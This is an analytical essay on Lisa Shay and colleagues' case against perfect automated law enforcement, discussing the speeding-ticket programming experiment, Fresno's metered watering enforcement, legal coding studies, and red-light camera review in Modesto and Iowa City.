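# Lisa Shay's argument for human discretion and against perfect automated law enforcement

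## The case against perfect enforcement

Automated law enforcement is the use of computers and unattended sensors to detect offences and respond to them, with little or no human involvement. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are familiar examples. Between 2012 and 2016, a small group of scholars, most of them teachers at the United States Military Academy at West Point, argued that governments should not automate the whole process from detection to punishment, even if the machines worked well. They believed that the slowness and cost of ordinary policing were useful, as was discretion, an official's power to decide whether and how to apply a law in a particular case. They opposed perfect enforcement, in which the state detects and punishes every violation of a law, or prevents every violation.

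Lisa Shay is an electrical engineer. According to Cooper Union's *Lisa A. Shay*, she spent 30 years in the US Army, retired as a colonel and directed the electrical engineering programme at West Point before she became an associate dean at the Cooper Union, a college in New York, in September 2019. Her regular coauthors were Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor then at Samford University; Gregory Conti, a computer scientist at West Point; and John Nelson, who taught English and philosophy there. Shay was the first author of the group's first two papers and the last author of its law review article.

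The work began at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, where *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* (Shay, Conti and colleagues, 2012) examined the problems of handing enforcement to a computer. That July, in *Life Inside a Skinner Box*, a talk with Shay at the hacker convention DEF CON, Hartzog and Conti (2012) asked whether legislators had ever written laws with universal and perfect enforcement in mind. In a 2013 experiment, 52 programmers turned speed limits into code; Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* presents this as the next step from the first paper. *A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement* (Conti, Hartzog and colleagues), presented at We Robot in April 2014, was a draft of the general theory. The finished version, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), appeared in the 2015 volume of the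 Michigan State Law Review, though its footnotes cite websites visited in January 2016. It adds that designers who automate one part of the process should preserve human judgment and delay in another.

### What the authors mean by automation

Hartzog and colleagues define an automated law enforcement system as a computer system that takes input from unattended sensors, uses an algorithm to determine that someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds, for instance by warning the person or informing the police. They divide enforcement into three stages. Surveillance covers every means of detecting a possible offence, from a victim's report to a radar gun. Analysis means identifying the suspect and deciding guilt, including the trial and sentence if the case gets that far. Action means carrying out the penalty, from a posted ticket to prison. Hartzog (2013), in *Confronting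 Automated Law Enforcement*, a talk he gave alone under the first paper's title, described the stages as a feedback loop. Automating one stage creates pressure to automate the next, because cameras can flag far more violations than clerks can read.

A red-light camera system can carry out all three stages, surveillance, analysis and action, without anyone reviewing the case. In the surveillance stage, the camera photographs a car that enters the junction after the light has changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and photographs it again in the middle of the junction. In the analysis stage, software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner. In the action stage, the system prints a ticket and sends it by post.

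### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Legislators wrote most existing laws on the assumption that enforcement would be costly and sometimes lenient.
2. No general rule gives the right result in every case, so somebody must be able to make exceptions.
3. Obedience has value only where disobedience is possible.
4. Some lawbreaking leads to the reform of bad laws.
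5. Perfect enforcement applies a law in every case, and where it works by prevention it makes disobedience impossible.
6. Therefore governments should not aim at perfect enforcement, and should not automate the process from end to end.

Most laws now in force date from a time when every ticket took up someone's working time. Police could pursue only a fraction of offences, and Hartzog and colleagues think it likely that legislators drafted laws with that limit in mind. If so, a machine that brings the cost of each case close to zero changes a law's effect without changing its text. Hartzog and colleagues infer the legislators' assumption rather than document it from drafting records, but other writers have reached similar views. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, a law review article on preventing crime through technology, observes that citizens may accept a ban on minor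 or private misconduct on the understanding that it won't be fully enforced. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, more cynically calls the arrangement "optimal hypocrisy", in which the strict text satisfies activists while lax enforcement, which is harder to see, spares the larger number of voters with moderate views. Van Doren's example is a Maryland interstate with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where anyone who kept to the limit would risk being hit from behind. On this account, lax enforcement looks less like mercy than like a way for politicians to avoid a choice, which makes it harder to justify preserving.

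In any case, the high cost of enforcement in the past is mainly a reason to enforce less now. A city could respect the old assumption without relying on officers' judgment, by fining a random tenth of the speeders its cameras catch or by setting the cameras to ignore drivers who are only slightly over the limit.

The claim that no rule fits every case is different because it does call for a person with discretion. In the *Statesman*, Plato's speaker argues that no law could prescribe exactly what is best for everyone at once, since people and their actions differ and hardly anything in human life stays the same. Hartzog and colleagues apply this idea to software, where a programmer has to settle every exception before the system handles its first case. They borrow an example from Patrick Lin, who writes on the ethics of driverless cars. A human driver steers around a branch that sticks out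 into the road, while a car programmed never to cross a double yellow line may stop abruptly and cause a crash behind it.

Courts already recognise a necessity defence in some of these cases. It protects a defendant who broke the law to avoid a harm more serious than the one the law aims to prevent. The standard example is a driver who speeds to get an injured passenger to hospital. Shay and her coauthors add the example of a person under a restraining order whose only route home crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. A speed sensor can't detect that a passenger is injured, and halving the number of tickets would spare the driver only by luck, so a person has to hear the driver's explanation.

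The person who weighs a driver's excuse need not be a police officer. A defendant can raise necessity as a defence in court, so a city could automate detection and even the first ticket and still let the driver argue the case before a judge. Hartzog and colleagues object that the machine issues accusations at almost no cost, while the accused must use their own time to rebut them. Many people would presumably pay a small fine even if they had a good excuse. An officer who lets the driver go at the roadside spares them the work of contesting a ticket.

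Shay and her co-authors also argue that people under total enforcement would no longer be law-abiding, because they would have no choice in the matter. Zittrain (2008) had made much the same point in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, a book chapter on devices that their makers can control remotely. He argued that in a completely controlled environment, one cannot tell whether good behaviour expresses a person's character or only their circumstances.

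Shay and her coauthors' point about the freedom to obey counts heavily against prevention but much less against punishment, and they move between the two rather freely. Rich separates the two kinds of enforcement by the words "shouldn't" and "can't". Drivers who face a camera that catches every offender know they shouldn't run the light, but they can still do it and pay the fine. If a device senses the red light and applies the brakes, they can't. Rich calls a government mandate for such a device an impossibility structure, and notes that it applies to everyone, with no prior finding that a person is likely to offend. The point about obedience doesn't favour discretion either, since a driver whom an officer might let off is no freer to obey than one who faces a certain fine.

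Something similar is true of lawbreaking that leads to reform. Hartzog and colleagues ask what would become of protest like that of Martin Luther King, Gandhi and Henry David Thoreau in a society with perfect surveillance and enforcement. Thoreau, with slavery and the Mexican–American War in mind, told his readers to break the law if it required them to be agents of injustice to others. He went to jail for refusing to pay a tax, and King wrote one of his best-known defences of lawbreaking from a cell in Birmingham. Certain punishment did not defeat their protests, and publicity about the punishment helped, but enforcement that prevented them from breaking the law could have defeated them. This argument also supports limits on enforcement, but it gives little support to officers' discretion, which they may well use against the protesters.

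Zittrain gives a better political reason for keeping people in the process. Mass enforcement has traditionally needed many people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Police sometimes decline to fire on a crowd, and officials leak or stall when they think an order is abusive. A government that can act through a few device makers loses that check. This supports the kind of discretion people use when the law itself, or the regime behind it, has gone wrong.

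### Prevention, consistency and repeal

The argument against perfect enforcement applies poorly to some offences. Zittrain writes that few people would choose to tolerate a murder, which makes murder a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible. Rich uses drunk driving as the practical case and discusses a system that the US government and carmakers were then developing to detect alcohol and stop drunk drivers from driving. The offence requires a machine, the law defines it largely by a measurement, the harm is severe, and driving drunk does not help reform an unjust law. Prevention also has advantages over punishment that critics of automation tend to overlook. It saves the victim and spares the offender a prison term. It leaves police and prosecutors no choice about whom to pursue, and it raises no revenue from fines, so a city has no financial motive to misuse it.

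Rich also has reservations about perfect prevention. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit cannot rush someone to the hospital, and any emergency override invites abuse. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes a newspaper article in which Rich accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, where a prosecutor need not prove intent, but rejects it for most others. He argues that people have no right to commit crimes but do have a right to be free in their thoughts, "even when those thoughts turn to crime". Hartzog and colleagues quote both Rich and Zittrain and still warn against perfect enforcement in general. They offer little against preventing drunk driving in particular beyond Rich's remark that even this simple case raises a tangle of legal and policy problems. Their conclusion would be easier to defend with an exception for offences of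 this sort.

They more readily concede that automation can hold all citizens to the same standard and reduce the harm done by biased officers. Zittrain likewise says that drivers cannot get special treatment from traffic cameras because of their race, wealth or gender. Any case for discretion has to account for losing these benefits.

A more basic objection is that legislatures, not lax enforcement, should fix bad laws. If a law does harm when the police apply it in full, the legislature should repeal it or reduce the penalty, so that everyone can see what the rule is. Zittrain reports this view but also offers a reason to doubt it, from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. Through a law, the legislature tells the public how to behave and tells judges what to do with offenders, and it can help if the two messages differ. A stern threat deters most people, while leniency that isn't publicized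 spares those with a good excuse. Writing the leniency into the statute would weaken the threat. This reply is somewhat persuasive for excuses such as duress, but much less so for a speed limit that nearly everyone ignores, because the public already knows about the leniency.

*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) applies the objection to filtered dragnets, digital searches that start from the details of a crime, run through data about many people, and show the police nothing until they find a very probable match. Examples include DNA matching and searches for phones near a crime scene. The article considers these tools dangerous because they work so well, even though they may intrude on privacy less than ordinary detective work does. It argues that American law makes too many things criminal, punishes them too harshly and gives police and prosecutors too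 much discretion, and that low detection rates have kept this bearable. If the state could detect nearly every offence, nearly everyone would depend on its choosing not to prosecute them.

The article proposes that courts use the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, to impose a bargain. Police could use filtered dragnets, but in return the criminal law would cover only conduct that people commonly recognise as heinous, punishments would fit the offence, and searches would have to be evenhanded. These changes would have to happen together, because cutting penalties before detection improves would bring a crime wave and a political backlash, while improving detection under the present statutes would expose far too many people to prison. The article concedes that this would require a very large change in constitutional doctrine.

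The diagnosis matches that of Shay and her coauthors, that American law has relied on weak enforcement. The prescription is nearly the opposite of theirs, since it treats discretion as part of the threat. It would deal with laws that nobody expected to see enforced in full. It would do less for the driver on the way to hospital, because even the drafters of a short and sensible criminal code will not foresee every case.

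### A test in Fresno

Whether people accept strict rules because enforcement is lax is partly an empirical question, which *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) examines in Fresno, California. Since the mid-1990s, the city has restricted outdoor watering in summer to three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors, known as water cops, patrolled for violations. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and the city punished 0.4% of violations. Smart meters at all 114,508 of Fresno's single-family homes could in principle have caught everyone who broke the rule.

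Between July and September 2018, the researchers and the city randomly assigned households to inspection by water cops or to automated enforcement by meter. Meter readings could not show whether water went to a sprinkler or a bath, so the automated system counted use in a forbidden hour as outdoor watering if it exceeded 300, 500 or 700 gallons, depending on the group. Fines also varied. On the standard schedule, a household paid nothing for its first month with a violation, $50 for the second and $100 for the third; other groups faced half or a quarter of those amounts. The analysis covered 88,904 households.

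Automated enforcement in Fresno raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by about 3%, but the number of households calling the utility rose by 654%, and complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%. The city had to suspend penalties for twelve days in August to catch up with the calls. Council members spoke of "Big Brother". Rich records the same phrase from the 1970s, when public anger led Congress to forbid a federal requirement for cars that would not start until the driver buckled up. Fresno stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum fine, allow more hours of watering, raise the threshold to 400 gallons and prohibit fines based on meter readings.

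This is roughly what one would expect if the rule and its lax enforcement had been a single package. Residents had lived with the restriction for two decades, and when enforcement became thorough, the council relaxed the rule too. There are other possible explanations, since Fresno had fought over water meters for years, with a lawsuit in 2006, and some callers alleged faulty meters or objected to the use of their data. Heavy users and the wealthy complained most. Browne and colleagues estimate that a citywide programme would have produced 4,090 extra calls in a summer, fewer than four for every hundred homes, so a fairly small minority may have been enough to end it. They add that the experiment does not address whether the watering rules were the right ones. It is evidence that people resist perfect enforcement of a rule they had tolerated, but it does not show whether they are right to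 resist.

Automation itself may have mattered, as well as the number of penalties. Among households that received a warning, those under automated enforcement were about 50% more likely to call than those under the water cops. This suggests that people may take a penalty more calmly from an official than from a meter, though the comparison is loose because inspectors and meters may catch different kinds of households.

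The fines bear on the proposal to cut penalties as detection improves. At a detection rate of 0.4%, a $50 fine costs the violator an average of 20 cents per violation; at full detection it costs $50, or 250 times as much. A lower fine would offset some of that increase, but in Fresno, reducing it to a half or even a quarter made little difference to violations or complaints. Raising the threshold did reduce complaints, but it saved less water. The pilot was short, and fines arrived only with the following month's bill, so households may have given little thought to the amounts. This limited evidence favours narrowing the offence over reducing the fine.

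## The speeding-ticket experiment

To narrow an offence, someone has to define exactly what counts as committing it, and in an automated system that person may be a programmer. Shay and her coauthors studied how programmers use this power in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), which also appears as chapter 11 of the essay collection *Robot Law*. They chose speeding, which looks like one of the easiest offences to automate. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, explains that speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a program apparently only has to check whether a car's speed is above the limit.

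### Fifty-two programs for one commute

The researchers took speed data for a commute of about an hour from the on-board computer of a late-model Toyota Prius and compiled a table of realistic speed limits by hand. They gave both to 52 programmers, who were third-year computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Working alone, each student had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

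Groups of students received different instructions, and the published accounts of those instructions don't quite agree. Ars Technica quotes a passage from the paper that describes three groups. One had to implement "the letter of the law", another received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy, and a third also heard a spoken briefing on the specification. But the quoted sentence about the second group is garbled, as if some words had dropped out. Robohub, reporting on the conference talk, mentions a choice between the letter of the law and its intent, which would mean tolerating minor infractions. The missing words may have told the second group to follow the intent, in which case only the third group had the specification. Either way, one group followed the letter of the law and at least one other worked from a specification. Neither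 account gives the number of tickets for each group, so it is unclear whether the specification made the programmers' results more consistent.

For the same hour of driving, some programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, particularly those who had followed the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Hartzog and colleagues later put the figure at more than 500 for a one-hour trip, on a route where there were never more than two police cars and often none. Assuming the car recorded its speed once a second, a driver could get 500 tickets by speeding for a little over eight minutes.

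Hartzog and colleagues use this figure to warn about automation, and add that few people would tolerate so many tickets. But other programs issued the same driver no tickets. The figure shows how harsh one interpretation of the law can be when a machine applies it to every measurement, and a city could automate speed enforcement without adopting that interpretation.

Some of the speeding was hardly the driver's fault. Practical Ethics reports that the car went over the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit. A program that follows the letter of the law would fine a driver who had taken every reasonable step to obey it.

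After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs were in force. According to Robohub, all but one said no, and she said yes only if she could add a backdoor exception for herself. Their answers are hard to interpret. Students whose programs issued hundreds of tickets had an obvious reason to refuse. Those whose programs issued none had little reason to fear fines, so they may have refused because they disliked the constant tracking or distrusted their own code.

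### Four totals from ten readings

The totals can differ this much without anyone making a mistake. For example, a hypothetical car's sensor records ten speeds in a 30 mph zone: 29, 31, 32, 30, 31, 36, 37, 34, 29 and 31.

| Rule in the program | Tickets | Legal question that the rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading over the limit | 7 | Is every measurement a separate offence? |
| One ticket per unbroken run over the limit | 3 | When does one offence end and the next begin? |
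| One ticket per run that goes more than 5 mph over | 1 | How much speeding is too minor to punish? |
| No ticket within 10 mph of the limit | 0 | Should the margin be as wide as the most lenient officers allow? |

Seven readings exceed 30 mph. They form three unbroken runs: 31 and 32; 31, 36, 37 and 34; and a single 31. Only the second run goes above 35, and no reading reaches 40.

A law that forbids driving faster than 30 mph does not settle how many tickets a driver should get. Legislators had little reason to define where one act of speeding ends, because an officer with a radar gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes one ticket. A programmer working with a continuous stream of readings has to supply that definition before the program can run.

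The programmer has further choices within these rules. Suppose an offence ends only after two consecutive readings at or below the limit, so that a momentary dip doesn't lead to a second fine. The three runs then merge into one, and the driver gets one ticket instead of three. Or suppose the 5 mph margin applies to the average speed of a run rather than its peak. The average of 31, 36, 37 and 34 is 34.5, so the driver pays nothing. With one ticket per reading, a sensor that measures speed twice as often would roughly double the fines for the same drive. Each of these choices may be a single number or condition in the code, but a judge who had to divide the drive into offences would be deciding a question of law.

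### What the disagreement supports

Shay and her coauthors concluded that a program applies its rules without bias but contains the bias of whoever wrote it. They used "bias" broadly, for any human judgment that goes into the code. The results support this conclusion well, but they are much weaker evidence for keeping officers' discretion, because no officers took part. Officers also disagree about whom to stop and how much speeding to tolerate, and 52 of them watching the same commute might also have varied widely in how many tickets they issued.

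A city would pick one of the 52 programs and apply the same rule to every driver, whereas police officers can differ in how strictly they enforce the limit. The disagreement among the programs matters because it shows how much discretion the programmers had. If a contractor writes the program, a private employee may end up deciding what counts as speeding, possibly without the legislature or the police noticing. Shay and her coauthors warned against outsourcing for this reason and wanted someone with the authority to make rules to make these decisions. The legal scholar Harry Surden, who moderated the conference session, said that something similar had already happened with the tax software TurboTax. According to Robohub's report of the discussion, the program contains many judgments about tax law that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

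To address this problem, Shay and her co-authors suggested that a committee or organisation set standards for automated enforcement, and that the code stay open to examination. They also called for a specification and rigorous testing. A legislature could, for instance, publish the ten readings above with the number of tickets it considers correct, and reject any program that gave a different number.

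These measures replace a hidden rule with a public one, but they don't give anyone discretion. The hills also require only a margin of a few miles per hour, which a programmer can add in one line. Practical Ethics distinguishes between a program that gets a fact wrong and one that lacks discretion we would like to keep. The post also asks whether legislators accept strict liability for speeding partly because they hope the police will not catch everyone. If they do, the specification should include some leniency, and legislators would have to say openly how much. The experiment gives good reason to write traffic law more carefully before anyone automates it, but the argument for leaving decisions to a person has to rest on situations that careful drafting can't cover.

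### Lawyers and programmers together

Careful drafting is also harder than it sounds. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legislation, describes how French government agencies turn statutes into code. Lawyers write a detailed specification that is supposed to settle each question of interpretation, and programmers write code from it, often without consulting the statute. After interviewing lawyers and programmers at one agency, the researchers concluded that this division of labour was artificial. They recommend that the two professions work side by side on a document that holds the legal text and the code together.

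Legal training doesn't remove the difficulty either. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) asked legally trained participants to turn provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into code. After manual and automated checks of the programming, the participants' versions were significantly more alike, but problems of interpretation remained. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two coders can make the same mistake.

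Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, followed the process more closely. They recorded 15 teams as each turned part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online tool that advises people about their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. The statute lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including those from fraud, family support payments, and student loans (unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship").

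Courts agree that each kind of debt a person has needs separate consideration, so this part of the task should have been mechanical. Only two of the 15 tools handled it correctly, one from a mixed team and one from a team of computer scientists. Several teams believed that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. Other tools ended their questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans might never learn that relief was possible.

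"Undue hardship", by contrast, calls for a judge's discretion. None of the teams without a law student recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six left users to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception altogether. All six mixed teams saw the problem. One built its tool to refer student debtors to a lawyer, and the other five made the courts' tests stricter, because a clear cutoff is easier to program. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line.

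The bankruptcy study supports Shay and her coauthors better than their own experiment does. Programmers in the speeding experiment made choices that ranged from very harsh to very lenient, whereas those in the bankruptcy study tended to make the law harsher because they had to write it as code, even when someone on the team knew better.

The study is also evidence against relying on a specification alone. Most of the law students wrote outlines or flowcharts of their designs, which served as small specifications. Several didn't cover what the tool should do for a person with more than one kind of debt, but the programmers still treated them as authoritative. When one law student noticed that the tool was skipping a question, the programmer replied that any fault must be in the student's outline, and the team changed nothing. In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student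 learned how the code fitted together and the programmer kept asking about the law.

Testing worked better. Escher and colleagues found the errors by inventing debtors with several kinds of debt and running them through each tool. The teams tested their tools too, but computer scientists did most of the testing, and in half of the mixed teams the law student did none. Good testing depends on the tester knowing what the right answer should be.

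These teams were small and inexperienced, and all finished within four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues caution against extending their results to commercial projects with large budgets and long schedules. A good specification might also well be enough for speed limits, which are far simpler than bankruptcy law. But the programmers' confidence is worrying. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide real cases, while none of the six law students was. The West Point programmers were much warier, perhaps because they were asked to imagine themselves as the drivers.

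### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even a perfect specification covers only the situations its drafters think of. The 2013 paper describes a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow but records a stop because its wheels were no longer turning. Another car drives along a freeway at 15 mph because a repair crew forgot to remove an electronic construction-zone sign. Hartzog and colleagues repeat both examples to support their claim that programmers must settle every exception in advance. They add that automated systems are completely predictable and always respond to the same input in the same way.

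Both claims were reasonable for the programs the students wrote, but they do not hold in the same way for language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can respond to an argument that nobody anticipated. If a driver wrote that a passenger was bleeding heavily and attached the hospital's record, a model could consider whether this amounts to necessity, even if no programmer had written a rule about bleeding passengers. So the need to settle everything in advance is no longer a general reason to keep machines out of the analysis stage.

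Language models might also make tickets easier to contest. When the 2013 discussion turned to YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which often remove legitimate videos, Surden suggested that appealing a takedown should be as easy as issuing one. A model that reads a driver's explanation and replies within seconds would come close to that.

It would not help with the car in the snow, however. The record is false, and a model that received only the record would probably treat the car as having stopped. An officer at the junction could see it slide through. Anyone can type that a passenger was bleeding, but an officer can check by looking at the back seat. These examples are reasons to keep people at the surveillance stage, where they can notice facts that the sensors miss. They are weaker reasons to have a person make the final decision after the facts are collected.

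Language models also make hidden legal choices harder to find. An auditor can search an ordinary program for the speed tolerance and find the number 5. A model's decision to ticket a driver doing 34 in a 30 zone may depend on its training and the wording of its instructions, and the tolerance need not appear anywhere in the code. Publishing the code would therefore achieve less than Shay and her coauthors hoped, and testing would matter more. Testers would need to try the same excuse in many wordings, since a model's decision may depend on how a driver writes as well as on what happened.

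A model may even give different answers to identical cases, so that only one of two drivers with the same excuse has to pay. That difference is due to chance. The authors used "indeterminacy" to mean room for a person to interpret what the sensors leave out, and a less predictable model doesn't provide that.

Hartzog and colleagues also argue that people should interpret laws because people have to live under them, whereas a computer neither gains nor suffers from a law, just or unjust. This objection concerns who is entitled to judge, so a more capable model would not remove it. The objection is strong when the penalty is prison. For a small fine, many drivers might reasonably prefer whichever judge is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. To find out which is, researchers would have to have officers, judges and language models assess the same drives and excuses, and compare their decisions.

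## Red-light cameras and human review

Shay and her coauthors propose a "conservation principle" for combining machines with people, not a ban on cameras. Hartzog and colleagues state that a government that automates surveillance, analysis or action should generally preserve inefficiency and indeterminacy "proportionally and explicitly" elsewhere in the process. By inefficiency they mean the time, money and labour that limit how much enforcement takes place. Red-light cameras are a good test of the principle because cities have chosen very different levels of human involvement.

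### A person after each automated stage

Human review usually comes after the automated step. If cameras detect the offences, a person checks the footage, or at least the parts the software has flagged. If software also decides who is guilty, a person reviews the decision. If the system also imposes the penalty, a person hears the driver's appeal.

An appeal protects drivers much less than a check before the ticket goes out, because the accused have to do the work. Hartzog and colleagues compare this to telephone systems that shield an office from the public by making callers go through menus and hold music before they reach a person. Such delays limit complaints without slowing enforcement. The rule would be clearer if it added that the government, not the accused, should bear the burden of the inefficiency.

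The authors list people as one of three sources of inefficiency. Another is legal and technical limits, which they call governors. For example, police have the technology to tap far more phones than they do, but the law requires them to get authorisation first. The third is public resistance, since people who object to surveillance can make it more expensive or less certain to work.

A chapter of Iowa's state code, Iowa Legislature's *Automated Traffic Enforcement*, now requires permits for speed cameras and restricts how cities use the revenue. Cities must justify each request on grounds of road safety. According to City of Davenport's *New Automated Traffic Enforcement Regulations* (2025), the state approved four fixed and 21 mobile locations there and refused six fixed and three mobile ones. The law does not cover red-light cameras. A permit system preserves some inefficiency in enforcement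 by reducing the number of drivers whom cameras can catch, but it does not preserve indeterminacy, because it gives nobody the power to excuse a particular driver.

### How much is proportional?

Hartzog and colleagues never say how much inefficiency is proportional. Elsewhere they want it preserved "correspondingly" or "relatively", and in the conclusion they ask for "an adequate amount". They admit that the theory needs refinement in specific circumstances.

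The word could mean very different things. Suppose an officer with a radar gun spends two and a half hours a day writing ten tickets, at 15 minutes each. The city then installs a camera that records 400 violations a day. If the city keeps the total labour the same, the officer has about 22 seconds for each case and can do little more than click "approve". If it keeps the labour per case the same, officers must spend 100 hours a day on review, which leaves little reason to have the camera. If it keeps the number of tickets the same, it must discard 390 of the 400 cases, either at random or by some rule.

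Shay and her co-authors come closest to a measure when they suggest grading enforcement systems by degree of automation, as engineers grade self-driving cars from level 0 to level 5. The grade could depend on whether people review the decisions, whether the process runs at machine speed and whether anyone is physically present. But they don't assign any grades or say how much automation one reviewer offsets. Their principle therefore rules out a system with no people in it, but doesn't help a city decide whether to hire one reviewer or ten.

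They also see an advantage in leaving the amount of leniency unstated. A system that detects every offence forces officials either to punish everyone or to ignore known violations, and they worry that open toleration might undermine the rule of law. They suggest that preserving some inefficiency may avoid having to set "principles of forgiveness in stone". This is in some tension with their speeding experiment, which gave good reason to publish tolerances.

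### Forty cases a morning in Modesto

In Modesto, California, a company called Redflex ran the red-light cameras, and a police officer approved every ticket. Hartzog and colleagues take the example from a December 2013 Ars Technica article. Each morning the officer, Steve Silva, who had 34 years' experience, found about 40 possible violations on Redflex's website. For each one, he checked whether the car was over the line, the light was red and the photograph was clear, and he compared the driver's picture with state licensing records. This took him a few hours. He gave drivers the benefit of any doubt and rejected about 20% of the cases.

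Without Silva, eight more people a morning would have received tickets on weak evidence. The 20% figure is one officer's estimate of the share of cases he could not prove to his own satisfaction, not the cameras' error rate. Some of those drivers probably did run the light, but a large vehicle blocked the view of the line or the photograph was too poor to identify them. A less scrupulous officer might have rejected far fewer cases.

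Silva's review left room for doubt about the evidence and for some mercy in very close cases. It did little for a driver with a good excuse, because Silva did not check why the driver had run the light.

The review took a moderate amount of time. If "a few hours" means three, Silva had four and a half minutes for each case. Ten times as many cases would take 30 hours a day, so careful review limits the number of tickets, much as Shay and her co-authors intend. It no longer does so if the city responds to a longer queue by giving its reviewers less time for each case.

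Reviewers also have to catch misread number plates. Savicevic and Miner (2025), in *Automated License Plate Readers In Iowa*, cite a study that found an error in one of every ten readings by plate readers, which photograph every passing car and can alert police when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles. Most of these misreadings probably match nothing on the list and do no harm. In a ticketing system, a misread plate may well belong to another driver, who then gets the fine. At the same error rate, four of Modesto's 40 cases would have had the wrong plate. Silva's comparison of the driver with the licensing records would probably have caught most of these, but a city that tickets the registered owner without looking at the driver needs someone to read the plate again.

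Outsiders struggle to learn how often such errors occur. Savicevic and Miner asked 48 Iowa law enforcement agencies for records about their plate readers. Of the agencies that had records of false alerts, only Story County released them, and the others claimed they were confidential. A police department that relies on human review to justify its cameras should at least publish how many cases its reviewers reject, and why.

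### An officer on the spot in Iowa City

Iowa City required much more human involvement than Modesto. A 2013 ordinance, quoted in SADO's *Automated Traffic Surveillance Developments* (2013), barred the city from using traffic cameras, plate readers or drones to enforce traffic law unless an officer or parking attendant was present, witnessed the violation and personally issued the ticket on the spot. Hartzog remarked in IAPP's *Iowa City proposes 3 in 1 anti surveillance bill* that this went beyond keeping an official "in the loop" at a remote terminal. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that the city had "embraced the conservation theory".

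The council's motives were less principled than that suggests, since passing the ordinance was an easy way to avoid a legal battle. Hennigan (2013), in *Iowa City passes what may be unique traffic surveillance law*, reports that the vote was 7–0 although four of the seven members still favoured red-light cameras. Residents had submitted a petition to make the council either ban the devices or hold a public vote, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Iowa had said it would consider suing if the city blocked part of the petition. The city had no cameras yet and expected none before the following year, and the council could reconsider the ordinance after two years.

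An officer on the spot has the same discretion as in an ordinary traffic stop. The driver also learns of the accusation at once and can ask about it. This partly answers Hartzog's objection, in Stanford CIS's *Perfect enforcement*, that red-light cameras make "the entire process less transparent".

But the ordinance made cameras nearly useless, because an officer who has to see the violation and stop the car could write the ticket without one. The city gave up enforcement wherever it had no officer, along with any revenue from automated fines. Philadelphia's red-light cameras, by comparison, brought in $17 million in 2013. The conservation principle is supposed to let a government automate one stage and keep people at another, but Iowa City's rule allowed so little automation that it was closer to a ban.

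The council has since weakened the ordinance but had not repealed it as of August 2024. That month it voted 4–3 to allow plate readers in city parking ramps and on some parking enforcement vehicles, according to Hunter (2024) in *IC City Council approves use of license plate readers in parking ramps*. It also exempted traffic cameras, which the city uses to investigate damaged or faulty signals. Neither change, as Hunter describes them, lets the city send red-light tickets by post. A city official expected the plate readers to save an hour of labour per ramp per day. Shay and her co-authors would call that hour a safeguard, but the council majority was willing to give it up for convenience.

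The ordinance had gaps even before the change. In a letter to a local magazine, Bergus (2024) quotes a memo in which the city attorney said that footage from traffic engineering cameras had been critical in solving assaults and homicides. Bergus thought this use violated the spirit of the ordinance, if not its letter. School Bus Fleet's *Stop arm cameras violate surveillance ban critics say* reports that critics also objected to school bus cameras that record drivers who pass a stopped bus. But the ordinance restricts the city, and the buses belong to the school district. Requiring an officer to hand over each traffic ticket does little to control who else records the street or what police do with the recordings.

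Modesto's arrangement applies the principle better, because it keeps most of the camera's benefit and still removes a fifth of the cases. Iowa cities have something similar. According to the Iowa League of Cities' *Automated Traffic Enforcement*, police there generally make the final decision on each image, and the registered owner can then contest the notice. A city could also let drivers send the reviewing officer an explanation before the fine is due. This would recover some of the leniency of a roadside conversation without putting an officer at every junction.

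### Biased officers and badly placed cameras

Officers who keep their discretion can also act on their prejudices. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote at length, argues that police often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to stop a driver and look for evidence of another crime. Stereotypes about race make this power especially dangerous. Being singled out for a stop demoralises the driver, and thousands of these stops alienate a whole community. Joh expects widespread automated enforcement to change policing dramatically, because police would lose this pretext for stops.

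In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh notes that car stops are the most common encounter most Americans have with the police. Joh thinks automation might reduce unnecessary police violence, but expects resistance from a public that dislikes mass enforcement and from police who would lose a useful way to investigate more serious crimes.

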